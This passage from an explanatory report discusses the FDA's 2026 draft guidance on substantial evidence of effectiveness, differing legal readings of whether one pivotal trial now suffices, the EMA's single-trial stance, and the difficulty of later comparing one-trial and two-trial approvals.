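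The FDA gave more detail in the June draft guidance, but commentators disagree about how much it changes. AMR.Solutions' *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) describes it as clarifying a principle the FDA has applied since 1998. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify running only one. Both readings can be correct because the legal standard is the same, but who has to justify their choice affects how often companies run a second trial.

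The draft is not yet in force, and comments on it closed on 22 September. Prasad and Makary have left their posts. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally compelling and considerably stronger than the usual threshold requires. In September its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", Clinical Supply Leader reports.

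An industry expert told Al-Faruque that future data would allow a comparison between the one-trial and two-trial models. That would require retesting the approved drugs, and fewer patients may agree to a trial in which they might receive a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor.
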